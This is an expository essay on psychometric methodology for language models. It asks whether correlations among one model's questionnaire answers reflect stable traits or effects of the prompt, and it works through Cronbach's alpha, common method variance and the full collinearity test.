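# Whether one AI model's correlated self-reports show stable traits or effects of the prompt

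## What are researchers doing when they give a questionnaire to a language model?

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of writing to take in text and produce more text. Its developers then train it further to behave as an assistant. Because it can answer questions in ordinary language, researchers have begun to give it the questionnaires that psychologists use on people and to score its answers in the same way. *Humanizing LLMs* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes many of these questionnaires. The Big Five Inventory has 44 short statements about openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The IPIP-NEO covers the same five dimensions with 300 statements in its original version, the Short Dark Triad covers manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy with 27, and the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule covers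 mood. A few researchers write questionnaires specifically for models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) presents one whose scales include verbosity and guardedness.

Models' answers to different questionnaires tend to correlate. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models a battery of 45 questionnaires on subjects from personality and values to well-being, and a single dimension accounted for 47.1% of the variance in the models' scores. Psychologists often take strong correlations in human data as a sign of a trait. Whether they also indicate a trait in a model, especially when one model gives all the answers, depends on how the model produces those answers.

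### How a model fills in a questionnaire

The prompt is everything the model receives as input. The neutral prompt that Plisiecki and colleagues used opens with a line introducing a psychometric questionnaire and an instruction to reply with a single integer. It then gives the questionnaire's own instructions, if it has any, the answer scale (for example, 1 for "strongly disagree" up to 5 for "strongly agree"), and one statement, which psychologists call an item. The model usually replies with a number, which a script records, but 5,113 of the 72,150 requests under the neutral prompt (about 7%) gave no usable number.

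A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable answer, so the same prompt should give the same number every time. At temperature 1.0, it draws at random according to the probabilities, so four identical requests might return 4, 4, 3 and 5. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, used temperature zero to remove sampling noise. Plisiecki and colleagues deliberately kept 1.0, reasoning that independent noise weakens correlations, so any shared structure they still found would be harder to dismiss. A run is one complete set of answers sampled from a model under one prompt.

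Researchers also have to decide whether to include the model's earlier answers in the prompt. They can put each item in a fresh context, meaning a new conversation without the other items, as *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (2026) does. People can't take a test this way because they remember their earlier answers. Researchers can also put all the items into one conversation, so every answer becomes part of the prompt for the next item. Meyer and colleagues used fresh contexts for their main results and ran the one-conversation version as a check.

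The prompt can also specify who the model should answer as. Plisiecki and colleagues ran the same items under two more framings. In one, they asked the model for a prototypical human's answers and told it not to answer as an AI. In the other, they asked it to answer as itself, using "functional analogs" of human experience.

### Why psychologists read correlations as traits

A scale is a set of items that researchers score together. Take a toy scale for neuroticism, roughly the tendency to worry and get upset, with four items. "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool" are examples that Meyer and colleagues give; "I am feeling anxious" and "I am feeling relaxed" are an opposed pair from *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*. Here are invented answers from five people, on a scale from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree):

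| Person | I worry about things | I am feeling anxious | I keep my cool | I am feeling relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Ben | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Cleo | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Dev | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Eva | 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 |

Each row is a case, and in human research a case is nearly always a person. Agreeing with the two forward-keyed items on the left indicates more neuroticism, while agreeing with the two reverse-keyed items on the right indicates less. The inter-item correlation between worrying and keeping cool across the five rows is −0.9. Before adding up a score, researchers flip the reverse-keyed answers, so a 1 becomes a 5 and a 2 becomes a 4. All six correlations among the four items are then positive, ranging from 0.5 to 0.9 with a mean of about 0.72.

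Cronbach's alpha turns this mean into a single figure for how closely the items move together. With k items and a mean correlation r̄, the version that Meyer and colleagues report is

α = k·r̄ / (1 + (k − 1)·r̄).

The toy scale has an alpha of 0.91, which most researchers would call excellent. But alpha also rises with the number of items. Items that correlate at only 0.3 give an alpha of 0.63 if there are four of them and 0.90 if there are twenty, so a long scale can look very coherent even when its items are only modestly correlated.

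Factor analysis estimates a small number of unobserved quantities, called factors, that would reproduce the whole pattern of correlations. Principal component analysis, a related method, finds the weighted sum of the items that captures the most variance. In the toy data, this sum, called the first component, captures about 79% of the variance. The 47.1% that Plisiecki and colleagues found is the same kind of figure, but with whole questionnaires instead of items and models instead of people.

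The simplest explanation for why Ana's answers go together is that she is more prone to worry than Eva and that this disposition affects every answer she gives. The items are worded differently, so a slip on one is no reason to expect the same slip on the next. The reverse-keyed items strengthen this explanation, since someone who merely liked high numbers would have agreed with all four statements. Real human data show the same pattern as the toy table, with average answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed neuroticism items correlating at −0.82 among the 20,993 people in the reference sample of Meyer and colleagues.

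Still, the correlations and alpha show only that something moves the answers together, not what it is. Concluding that this shared factor is a trait requires other evidence.

### Common method variance

Survey researchers have worried about that step for more than sixty years. They call the main threat to it common method variance, which *Common Method Biases in Behavioral Research* (Podsakoff, MacKenzie and colleagues, 2003) defines as variance "attributable to the measurement method rather than to the constructs the measures represent". Answers can correlate because of how researchers collected them.

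*Common Method Bias* (Podsakoff, Podsakoff and colleagues, 2024) averaged seven studies that divided the variance in human questionnaire measures by source. About 41% came from what the researchers wanted to measure, 24% from the method and 33% from random error. Method variance counts as consistency in the calculation of alpha, so it makes a scale look more reliable than it is.

It also creates correlations between scales that have nothing to do with each other. The 2003 review by Podsakoff and colleagues gives the arithmetic. Write t for the share of a measure's variance that comes from the trait and m for the share that comes from the method. The observed correlation between measures x and y is then

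r(x, y) = R(traits)·√(t(x)·t(y)) + R(methods)·√(m(x)·m(y)),

where R(traits) is the true correlation between the two traits and R(methods) the correlation between the two method effects. For typical attitude measures m is about 0.41 and R(methods) about 0.56. Two attitudes with no relation at all will therefore show a correlation of about 0.23. The same sum gives only 0.52 for two attitudes that are perfectly related, because t is just 0.30, so method and noise can hide a real relation as well as invent a false one.

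Answers to a questionnaire can correlate partly because of how they were collected. *Common method bias in PLS-SEM* (Kock, 2015) gives the example of instructions that push different respondents' answers in the same general direction. It also cites social desirability, the pull towards the answer that sounds good. In a 1953 study cited in a 2024 review by Podsakoff and colleagues, judges' ratings of how desirable an item sounded correlated at 0.87 with how likely people were to endorse it. Item order had a small but clear effect. Answers to items on unrelated subjects correlated at 0.04 when the items were six places apart and at 0.09 when they were neighbours. The evidence on answer format is mixed. One comparison found a relationship 39% larger when both measures had the same number of answer points, but two studies found no effect of sharing a format as such. Correlations between two measures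 were also on average 1.6 to 2.5 times as large when the same person supplied both as when different people did. Some survey researchers think the whole problem is overblown, and the size of the effect clearly varies between studies.

Most of this list applies to language models, especially the first entry, because a model's prompt puts the same instructions in front of every item. Using a fresh context for each item removes order effects and the influence of earlier answers, but the instructions and answer scale still appear every time. Models can also react to details that few people would notice. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) cites a study in which models' moral judgements shifted substantially when the researchers relabelled "Case 1" as "(A)". Researchers can also write much more forceful instructions than those on a paper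 form, and can even tell the model which personality to have.

### Three explanations for the same correlations

Suppose one model has answered the four neuroticism items many times, and its answers correlate as strongly as those in the table. (Correlations require cases that differ, and explaining why they differ when only one model answers is a separate problem.) We can compare three explanations for these correlations.

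The model may have a trait, a lasting disposition of the kind the scale was designed to measure. If a trait explains why the model tends to choose anxious answers, the model should also tend to choose them under other instructions and on items about worry that nobody has tried on it yet.

The correlations may instead come from a prompt-induced shared factor, which is a shift in many answers at once caused by the model's input. The cause could be the instructions, the framing, an assigned persona, or earlier answers in the same conversation. If half the runs began with a sentence telling the model that it had had a terrible week, reported worry and anxiety would probably go up in those runs, and reported coolness and relaxation would go down. Alpha would then be high, and every correlation would have the expected sign. But the pattern would vanish from a set of runs that all left the sentence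 out.

The third possibility is a stable answering habit other than the trait being measured. The simplest is directional response bias, a tendency to choose one end of the scale, or one labelled option, regardless of the item's content. Lin mentions models that endorse both "I am an introvert" and "I am an extrovert", which is hard to interpret as a level of extraversion. A habit of always giving the most respectable answer is harder to spot. A model with this habit will deny worrying and claim to stay calm, so its answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items will differ as low neuroticism predicts, even though they come from a lasting disposition to give respectable answers.

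A model's answers to a questionnaire can reflect both stable traits and effects of the prompt, in which case it is useful to ask how much each contributes.

### Who uses the answers

The explanation matters differently to different users. Similarly, Lin argues that a study needs more evidence to attribute stable psychological patterns to a model than to use the model to label texts, and that some studies claim such patterns with only enough evidence to justify using the model for labeling.

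Safety evaluators want to know whether a model is inclined to take risks or make harmful choices. Meyer and colleagues studied risk preference for this reason, using both questionnaires and choices between lotteries. Evaluators need a score that predicts what the model will do later, under prompts they did not write. The score can do this only if it reflects a trait. If the model picks option B regardless of its content, the score does not measure its risk preference.

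Developers shape the character of their products through training after the first, general stage, and as Meyer and colleagues note, they publish long specifications of the values and personality they intend. A trait would result from that training, whereas a developer could quickly change a prompt-induced factor by editing the instructions. Such a factor could still be important, because if a product always runs under the same instructions, its users see only the character that those instructions produce.

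The stakes are higher and the evidence is thinner in research on AI welfare, which studies whether a model could fare well or badly in a morally relevant sense. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) reports giving models the Ryff scale, a human well-being questionnaire on six subjects such as autonomy, purpose in life and self-acceptance. Answers that stayed coherent despite distractions and changes to the prompt could, on this approach, provide some evidence of a stable welfare state. *Don't Ask* (2026) uses more direct questions, asking models to rate how happy or focused they are "right now" as a number. But a fixed answering habit also produces coherent answers and can survive a change of prompt just as well, so changing the prompt helps to rule out effects of the prompt but does little to rule out a habit.

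The last group uses models as stand-ins for human participants, for instance to try out a survey before paying people to take it. These researchers put a persona in the prompt and hope that the model will answer as such a person would. They therefore want the prompt to produce a shared factor in the answers, and a strong trait of the model's own would get in the way. According to Lin, they have to show that the answers in aggregate match data from a well-defined human population. A tendency to agree with everything would spoil that match for every persona.

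## With only one model answering, what makes the answers vary together?

If only Ana had filled in the toy questionnaire, the table would hold a single row of answers (5, 4, 1 and 2), and nobody could compute a correlation without a second row. Researchers who study one model also start with a single row and have to produce more. They can repeat the questions, put the whole battery into one conversation, reword the prompt, assign personas or add other models. Each method makes the answers vary for different reasons, so a correlation of 0.4 means different things depending on where the rows came from.

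### Why a constant trait adds nothing to a correlation

Write X(j) for the answer to item j in one row of the table:

X(j) = c(j) + a(j)·P + e(j)

P is the push that the prompt in that row gives to the answers. The loading a(j) is how strongly item j responds to the push, and e(j) is noise from random sampling. The constant c(j) covers everything that stays the same as long as the same model answers the same item:

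c(j) = μ(j) + b(j)·T

Here μ(j) is how much respondents in general agree with the item, T is the model's level of the trait, and b(j) is how strongly the item depends on the trait.

A correlation is a covariance divided by two standard deviations, and the covariance of two items is the average product of their deviations from their own means. The mean of X(j) contains c(j), so c(j) cancels when we subtract the mean, and the trait goes with it. What remains is a(j) times the difference between this row's prompt and the average prompt, plus noise. If the noise in one item is unrelated to the noise in the other and to the prompt, multiplying and averaging gives

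cov(X(j), X(k)) = a(j)·a(k)·var(P)

and T has disappeared.

If ten items each have a loading of 0.6 on P, and P has a variance of 1 and the noise a variance of 0.64, then each answer has a variance of 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. Any two answers have a covariance of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, which is also their correlation because the variances are 1. Cronbach's alpha for the ten items is 3.6/4.24, or 0.85. Most psychologists would be happy with a scale that had this alpha, but the trait contributed nothing to it. If the developers retrained the model so that T tripled, the average answers would change but alpha would still be 0.85. It would also be 0.85 for a model that had no such trait. Reverse-keyed items don't help, because their loadings on P can have the opposite sign, as they would with the sentence about a terrible week.

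The researchers also determine var(P) by choosing how different their prompts are. With the same model and items, doubling the standard deviation of P raises the correlation to 0.69 and alpha to 0.96, while halving it lowers them to 0.12 and 0.58.

The trait does affect the average answers, or mean profile. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits*, ran a Chinese version of the BFI-2, a 60-item successor to the Big Five Inventory, 100 times on DeepSeek. The model averaged 57.9 on agreeableness and 18.4 on neuroticism, on scales that run from 12 to 60. If DeepSeek has these traits, they affect those two averages, but so do the general appeal of the items, any fixed answering habit and the average effect of the prompt. One model's means can't separate these influences.

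(The equation ignores the fact that an answer can't go above 5. An extreme trait could therefore pin an item to the end of its scale and weaken its correlations, but it still couldn't create any.)

The choices of cases compare as follows:

| Cases | What differs between rows | What can make answers correlate |
|---|---|---|
| Runs, with a fresh context for each item | Sampling noise | Nothing, so the expected correlation is zero |
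| Runs, with the whole battery in one conversation | Sampling noise and the earlier answers | Carry-over from one answer to the next |
| Prompt versions | Instructions or framing | A prompt-induced shared factor |
| Personas | The character in the prompt | A prompt-induced shared factor, often a strong one |
| Different models | The model itself | Traits, answering habits and anything else that differs between models |

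### Asking the same question again

If a researcher repeats the same prompt in fresh contexts, P never changes, so var(P) is zero, which makes every expected correlation zero. Each answer is drawn separately, so a model that gives "I worry about things" a 4 in 70% of conversations and a 3 in the rest will do so whatever it answered to "I keep my cool" in another conversation. In a real table of 100 runs, the correlations would mostly fall between −0.2 and 0.2, and alpha would also be close to zero. A model with a strong trait and a model with none would both produce this result.

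Repeated runs of one model often give the same answers, leaving no variation to correlate. When runs at temperature zero are identical, the correlation is undefined because its formula divides zero by zero. In practice, some models still vary at that setting. Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *CAPE*, gave seven models a 120-item personality questionnaire three times at temperature zero, with a fresh context for each item. Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B repeated every answer, but GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the same answer all three times on only 87% of the items and GPT-4 Turbo on 84%. Even many more runs may not produce variation. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), where models answered a clinical questionnaire as fictional patients, 30% of the combinations of item and condition had the same score in all 50 runs.

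In *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) compared 401 runs from each of three GPT models with 365 human participants, treating each run as if it were a person. They used two questionnaires, one covering six dimensions of personality and one covering dark traits such as sadistic cruelty. GPT-4 Turbo gave some items the same answer in every run, which ruled out factor analysis. On the dark-trait questionnaire, the answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had too little in common to justify factor analysis. On the personality questionnaire, the expected six factors fitted the human data only moderately well, but the solution for GPT-3.5 Turbo contained impossible correlations above 1, and the calculation for GPT-4 did not converge. Peereboom and colleagues concluded that the constructs these questionnaires measure in humans may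 not exist in language models.

I think that goes beyond the data, because a trait that stayed constant across 401 runs of one model would not produce a six-factor structure.

We should therefore expect its absence whether or not the trait exists. Peereboom and colleagues were aware of this difficulty. They asked whether a model is more like an individual or a population, pointed out that nobody can validate a questionnaire on a single individual, and assumed a population. Their results count against one version of that assumption. They put whole questionnaires into the prompt, so if each run had drawn a new human-like respondent and kept to that character throughout, the runs should have differed in roughly the way people differ. Each run also had its own temperature, between 0 and 1. A higher temperature makes less likely answers more common, which pulls extreme averages towards the middle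 on many items at once, so temperature is a shared factor too.

### Are models less stable than people?

Wang and colleagues compared how stable models and people were across repeated tests. Sixty people twice took a Myers-Briggs questionnaire, the BFI-2 and five reworded versions of them, with two weeks between sittings. The correlations between the two sittings ranged from 0.716 to 0.931. Four models took every questionnaire 100 times, and the variances of their scores ranged from 0.97 to 14.62. Wang and colleagues concluded that the models were much less stable than the people.

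But a retest correlation and a variance aren't comparable. The correlation is high when people differ from each other much more than each person's score changes between tests, while a single model's variance measures only how much that model's own scores change. The human retest correlation for extraversion was 0.889. If people's scores had a standard deviation of 8 points (an invented but plausible figure), each person's score would vary around its own average with a variance of (1 − 0.889) × 64, or about 7.1. GPT-4o's variance on the same scale was lower, at 5.1.

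A fairer comparison treats the four models as the cases. The expected correlation between two runs is then the variance between models divided by the sum of that variance and the average variance within a model. The published means and variances for the original BFI-2 give these figures:

| Scale | 60 people, two weeks apart | Four models, any two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.89 | 0.76 |
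| Agreeableness | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Neuroticism | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Openness | 0.86 | 0.87 |

On this measure the models look about as stable as the people, but four models are far too few for precise figures, and high values wouldn't establish traits. On all five scales, the two small models, ChatGLM3-6B and Llama 3.1 8B, averaged within seven points of 36, the score for always choosing the neutral option. Much of the variance between models may come from the difference between two models that answer near the middle and two that don't. It is also unclear what varied between runs, since Wang and colleagues report fixing the random seeds, which would normally make repeated runs identical.

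### When earlier answers affect later ones

Putting the whole battery into one conversation breaks the assumption that the noise in different items is independent, because a chance 5 on the first item can affect the answer to the second.

In an invented example with only forward-keyed items, suppose every run starts from the same prompt and each answer's deviation from its average is half the previous answer's deviation plus new noise. Neighbouring items then correlate at 0.5, items two places apart at 0.25 and items five places apart at 0.03. If four worry items stand next to each other, their mean correlation is 0.35 and their alpha is 0.69. If four items on other subjects separate each worry item from the next, alpha drops to 0.06. The trait contributes to neither alpha.

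Sandhan and colleagues tested for carry-over by editing the conversation so that the model appeared to have answered C, the middle option, to every earlier item. Without the edit, their models chose C on only two or three of the 120 items. With it, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo chose C on 30 to 35 items, while Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B switched to C completely. Sandhan and colleagues take the GPT models' resistance as a sign of intrinsic personality. It does show that something other than the conversation affected their answers, but that could be a fixed habit of avoiding the middle option.

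They also tested the items in random order, grouped by trait, and rotating through the five traits in turn. The average profiles of the two GPT models hardly changed, but those of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B shifted considerably, especially when items on the same trait were grouped together. The experiment compared averages, not correlations between items, so it doesn't show how much alpha would change. Still, copying would inflate alpha most in the grouped order, and many published questionnaires given in one conversation could have the same problem.

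Seeing earlier answers can also make a model look more consistent. When Sandhan and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 Turbo at three temperatures, it gave the same answer at all three on 41% of items in fresh contexts and 72% in a running conversation. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share fell from 40% to 24%. Unrelated conversation can shift the scores too. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs*, symptom scores rose over nine neutral exchanges in four of five models. If a researcher used successive points in such a conversation as cases, items whose scores rose together would correlate.

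### Changing the prompt, the persona or the model

In the worked example, the cases are prompt versions, and variation in P produces correlations of 0.36. Personas work the same way but usually have a stronger effect, because the researcher explicitly tells the model to be a different kind of person. Serapio-García and colleagues used personas as simulated respondents. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models answered an ADHD questionnaire as characters with high, moderate or low symptoms. Differences between repeated conversations accounted for 6.8% of the variance in self-reported scores and the choice of model for 0.3%, so most of the variation must have come from the personas and prompts, alone or in combination with the model.

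The correlations in such a table depend on how the personas are written. If the anxious characters are also the lonely ones, anxiety and loneliness will correlate. If the descriptions don't mention loneliness, the correlation depends on what the model has learned about how people describe anxious characters. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini's answers were largely predictable from the persona. That makes personas useful for studying how a model portrays people, but the correlations don't measure the model's own level of any trait.

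The trait T varies only across different models. The covariance then gains the term b(j)·b(k)·var(T), so the trait can contribute to the correlations. Plisiecki and colleagues gave a battery to 50 models, so the large first component in their data could partly reflect traits. It could also reflect differences in answering habits or in how models understand the instructions. The component describes how models differ from each other, which needn't match how one model's answers vary.

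Pooling runs from several models in one table can mix up variation within models with variation between them. Suppose we pooled the 400 BFI-2 runs from Wang and colleagues, 100 from each of four models. Agreeableness and neuroticism would correlate at about −0.92 even if the two scores were unrelated within every model, because the two models with high average agreeableness have low average neuroticism. The sample size for this correlation is effectively four, the number of models, rather than 400. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) avoids this problem by estimating effects within and between 11 models separately. It also creates the variation within each model in two ways, with a grid of parameter settings and with personas.

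### The same problem in human psychology

Psychologists faced this problem long before language models. Most of their studies measure many people once. By 1952, Raymond Cattell was also using what he called P-technique, which measures one person on many occasions and looks for factors in how that person's answers change. These factors can differ from those found by comparing many people.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003) explain why in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*. In the standard measurement model, a person's position on a trait is a constant, like T in the equation above. The model can support the claim that Einstein scored higher than John because he was more intelligent, but it doesn't describe how Einstein arrived at any particular answer or imply that his own performance would vary along the same dimension. Height is different because we know that making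 Einstein taller, say with platform shoes, would let him reach the same shelves as a taller man. Nobody has shown that intelligence or personality works like that.

They distinguish three possibilities. The same structure may hold between people and within each person, which they think plausible for moods or arousal. Different people may have different structures. Or a trait may be so stable that a person's repeated answers vary almost entirely through error and hardly correlate. They call such a trait "locally irrelevant" because it explains differences between people but no variation within one person. A constant T with fresh contexts is almost exactly this third case.

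Research on people suggests that the factor structure found across a group may not match the structure within each person. Borsboom and colleagues describe simulations by Molenaar and others in which each simulated person followed a different factor model. A model with one or two factors still fitted the data across people very well, even when it was wrong for most individuals. They also cite a 1998 study by Borkenau and Ostendorf that found substantial differences between the five-factor structure across people and the structures within individuals.

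Molenaar generalised the argument in 2004 using ergodicity, an idea from physics. Results carry over between the two levels only if everyone follows the same statistical model and that model doesn't change over time. He thought psychology was extremely unlikely to meet these conditions, according to MATILDA's *Ergodicity in psychology*. Borsboom and Haslbeck also accept, in *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories*, that results from one level rarely transfer to the other. Language models may fail the first condition as easily as people do, since a prompt that makes one model's answers vary together might not affect another's.

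The more controversial part of Borsboom and colleagues' 2003 argument is that a constant can't be a cause, so a person's trait doesn't cause that person's answers. Weinberger objected in 2015 that a latent variable must be a cause within the individual if it is a cause at all. Borsboom (2015), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, credits him with clearly spelling out the strong assumptions behind latent variable models. The dispute makes no difference to the correlations in one AI model's answers. Training may well have given the model a disposition that affects every answer, but the effect is the same in every row and so adds nothing to the covariance. Researchers could look for this effect by comparing versions of the model from before and after that training, but they would then be using different models as cases.

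Test theorists imagined brainwashing a person between sittings to define what that person's repeated, independent answers would look like. Borsboom and colleagues called the resulting assumption untestable. With a language model, starting a fresh context does roughly the same thing and takes almost no effort.

### Could the reactions themselves be the trait?

A defender of traits can reply that a trait need not be a fixed level. Walter Mischel and Yuichi Shoda proposed that personality consists partly of "if–then" patterns. For example, one person gets anxious when criticised, another when left alone. A model might likewise have a characteristic way of reacting to prompts. The equation would then represent the trait by the loadings a(j), which do affect the correlations, instead of the constant c(j).

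This is a reasonable point, and it means that correlations within one model can contain information about that model. But it changes the claim, because a neuroticism score is supposed to measure a level, which the correlations don't show. Two models with loadings of 0.6 on all ten items will have the same alpha of 0.85 even if one reports constant worry and the other almost none. The pattern of correlations also has to be characteristic of the model and persist when irrelevant details change. If every model reports more worry after reading about a terrible week, the reaction probably comes from the meaning of the sentence.

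*Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* (2023) includes a test of persistence. The researchers put simulated conversations on different topics before a values questionnaire and, for each value, ranked the topics by how strongly the model then expressed it. They repeated this with the answer options in different orders, correlated the rankings for every pair of orders and averaged the results. A higher average would mean that the model's apparent reactions to the topics are more stable and depend less on the order of the options.

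The same study found that seemingly irrelevant changes of context shifted ChatGPT's expressed values by up to 5.86 standard deviations, compared with at most 0.53 in human studies of priming and adolescent development. Some of that gap may arise because the standard deviation used to scale the shifts can be smaller for one model's answers than for a population's. Large shifts also don't show whether the pattern of correlations is stable. To test that, researchers need to give several models the same prompts, estimate each model's loadings, and repeat this with a new set of prompts. They can then check whether each model's new loadings are closer to its own original loadings than to those of the other models.

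## What can the full collinearity test show about one model's answers?

Researchers can check a model's existing answers for a shared factor before collecting new data. Survey researchers have several statistical checks for this, and the full collinearity test is one of the easiest to run because it needs only the scale scores and has a fixed cut-off.

Suppose a battery has five scales, covering neuroticism, loneliness, optimism, self-esteem and trust. The researcher starts by predicting the neuroticism score in each row from the other four scores with a linear regression. R² is the share of the variance in neuroticism that the other four scores predict. The variance inflation factor is then

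VIF = 1/(1 − R²).

The VIF is 1 if the other scales predict none of the scale's variance, 2 if they predict half of it, and 10 if they predict 90%. The researcher calculates the VIF for each of the other four scales in the same way and treats any value above 3.3, which means an R² above about 0.70, as a sign of common method variance.

Kock and Lynn (2012), in *Lateral Collinearity and Misleading Results in Variance-Based SEM*, proposed the full collinearity test for structural equation models, which link several scales through a set of regressions. Researchers routinely checked whether two predictors in a regression duplicated each other, but almost never checked whether a predictor duplicated the outcome. That duplication can look like a strong effect. To detect it, Kock and Lynn proposed entering every scale in the battery as a predictor of a dummy variable, which can hold random numbers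 because variance inflation factors (VIFs) depend only on the predictors.

### A clean survey and a contaminated one

Kock demonstrated the test in 2015 on two simulated surveys of 300 firms. Each survey had three scales of six items, answered from 1 to 7, and true effects of 0.45 between the scales. In the clean survey, each item depended on its own scale's factor with a weight of 0.7, and the rest was noise. In the contaminated survey, Kock added a method variable that differed from row to row and affected every item with a weight of 0.6. The squared weights give the shares of variance, so 49% of the variance in each contaminated item came from its scale's factor, 36% from the method variable and 15% from noise.

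| Scale | VIF, clean survey | VIF, contaminated survey |
|---|---|---|
| Collaborative culture | 1.541 | 2.619 |
| Use of collaboration technology | 1.472 | 2.347 |
| Competitive advantage | 1.739 | 3.720 |

One VIF above 3.3 is enough to fail, so the test correctly separated the two surveys. The contamination also inflated the estimated effects between the scales by 22% to 40%.

The usual validity checks did not detect the contamination. The first requires items to load strongly on their own factor, typically at 0.5 or more. The loadings were 0.69 to 0.77 in the clean survey and 0.89 to 0.92 in the contaminated one, so the contaminated items looked better. The second check uses the average variance extracted (AVE), the average share of item variance that a scale's factor accounts for. The square root of a scale's AVE should be larger than its correlation with any other scale. Contamination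 raised the largest correlation to 0.785, but it also raised the smallest square root to 0.901, so the scales still passed. Podsakoff and colleagues give an example of the same problem. If a scale has an AVE of 0.65 and the method contributes 24% of the item variance, the trait accounts for only 41%, below the recommended minimum of 50%.

Kock's demonstration is less reassuring if we change its settings a little. With a method weight of 0.5 instead of 0.6, the method contributes 25% of each item's variance, about the average that Podsakoff and colleagues report for human questionnaires. The largest expected VIF is then 2.9, and the survey passes. If we instead keep the weight at 0.6 but remove all true relationships between the three factors, the scales should still correlate at 0.41, entirely because of the method. Yet their VIFs will be only about 1.3, lower than any in Kock's clean survey.

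The contaminated survey failed the test because its method effect added to real relationships. But *The biasing effect of common method variance* shows that the method inflates correlations more when the true correlation is low, so the test is least sensitive to this inflation when it is largest.

### Where the 3.3 comes from

Kock and Lynn found that VIF thresholds of 10, 5 and 3.3 are common. The threshold of 10 is a general rule for regression, and 5 comes from structural equation models that estimate measurement error separately. The threshold of 3.3 comes from work on formative scales, whose items add up to the thing measured instead of reflecting it. For example, an index of recent stress might count a job loss, a divorce and a house move. These events needn't occur together, so a high VIF for one of them suggests that the index counts the same thing twice.

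In that work, researchers calculated VIFs for the items within one scale. Kock and Lynn applied the 3.3 cutoff to whole scales, but warned that it might well be too high for that purpose and called for more research on whether it was adequate. In 2015, Kock wrote that a model with no VIF above 3.3 "can be considered free of common method bias". He also suggested that a cutoff of 5 might suit software that corrects for measurement error, since the correction raises the correlations between scales. None of this shows that contamination begins at a VIF of 3.3.

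In Kock and Lynn's own example, high VIFs came from two scales that measured the same thing, not from the survey method. They analysed data on 290 product-innovation teams and found VIFs of 5.700 for success in sales and 5.668 for success in return on investment. The other three scales had VIFs between 1.1 and 1.6. The questionnaire's designer had written the items for one scale of team success, but a different person had split them into two when analysing the data. The two halves correlated at 0.905. Kock also accepts that VIFs tend to rise with the length of a questionnaire, because a longer one is more likely to contain questions with overlapping meanings.

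### The formula for equally correlated scales

We can see what the test responds to by supposing that all k scales in a battery correlate at r. The best prediction of one scale then uses the plain sum of the others. With every score standardised, the scale's covariance with this sum is (k − 1)r, and the variance of the sum is (k − 1)(1 + (k − 2)r). Squaring the covariance and dividing by the variance gives

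R² = (k − 1)r² / (1 + (k − 2)r),

and putting this into the definition of the VIF gives

VIF = (1 + (k − 2)r) / ((1 − r)(1 + (k − 1)r)).

The VIF depends only on how strongly the scales correlate, whatever the cause. With five scales and r = 0.5, it is 1.67, so the battery passes even if the prompt causes all of the correlation and therefore accounts for half the variance of every scale. If r is 0.8, the VIF is 4.05 and the battery fails, even when the respondents really do differ on five overlapping traits and the method contributes nothing.

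If all pairs of scales correlate equally, the cut-off of 3.3 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.83 for two scales, about 0.75 for five, and close to 0.70 for a very large battery. So a researcher could give a model a hundred scales and find that every pair correlated at 0.65, and all the scales would still pass the test.

If a battery has five of the ten-item scales from the single-model example in the previous section, all responding to the same push from the prompt, it easily fails the full collinearity test. Each pair of scales correlates at 0.85, and every VIF is about 5.3. The correlation between scales equals each scale's alpha because any two items correlate at 0.36, whether or not they belong to the same scale.

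The researcher is right to conclude that the five scales share something, but the result depends heavily on which prompts the researcher chose. With the same model and items, halving the standard deviation of the prompt's effect lowers the VIFs to 2.0, and the battery passes. Doubling it raises them to 18.8.

### What goes wrong when one model gives all the answers

The first difficulty arises when the prompt never changes. If all the runs are identical, the VIFs are undefined, as are the correlations. If the runs differ only through sampling noise, with a fresh context for each item, the VIFs will be close to 1. With five scales and 100 runs, chance alone gives a VIF of about 1.04.

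The model would get this excellent-looking result under any fixed prompt. If every run began with the sentence about a terrible week, neuroticism and loneliness scores might rise a lot, but each would rise by the same amount in every row. A constant prompt effect, like a constant trait, changes the averages but not the correlations.

In a human survey, shared instructions can make answers correlate if some people react to them more strongly than others. If everyone reacted identically, the test would miss the effect in humans too. One model under one prompt is very close to that case.

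The opposite problem occurs when researchers run a few prompts many times and count every run as an independent case. Suppose they run two prompts 500 times each, and switching prompts moves each of the five scale scores by four times the standard deviation of its repeated runs. Each pair of scales will then correlate at 0.8 or −0.8 across the 1,000 rows, and all five VIFs will be 4.05. Shifts this large are plausible, since the largest ones in the cultural-perspectives study described earlier were even bigger.

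Those VIFs don't show that one factor lies behind all five scales. One word in the second prompt might raise neuroticism while a different word raises trust. If the two prompts are the only source of large differences, the two scores will still move together perfectly apart from noise. More runs will make the estimated correlation more precise, but they won't separate the two effects.

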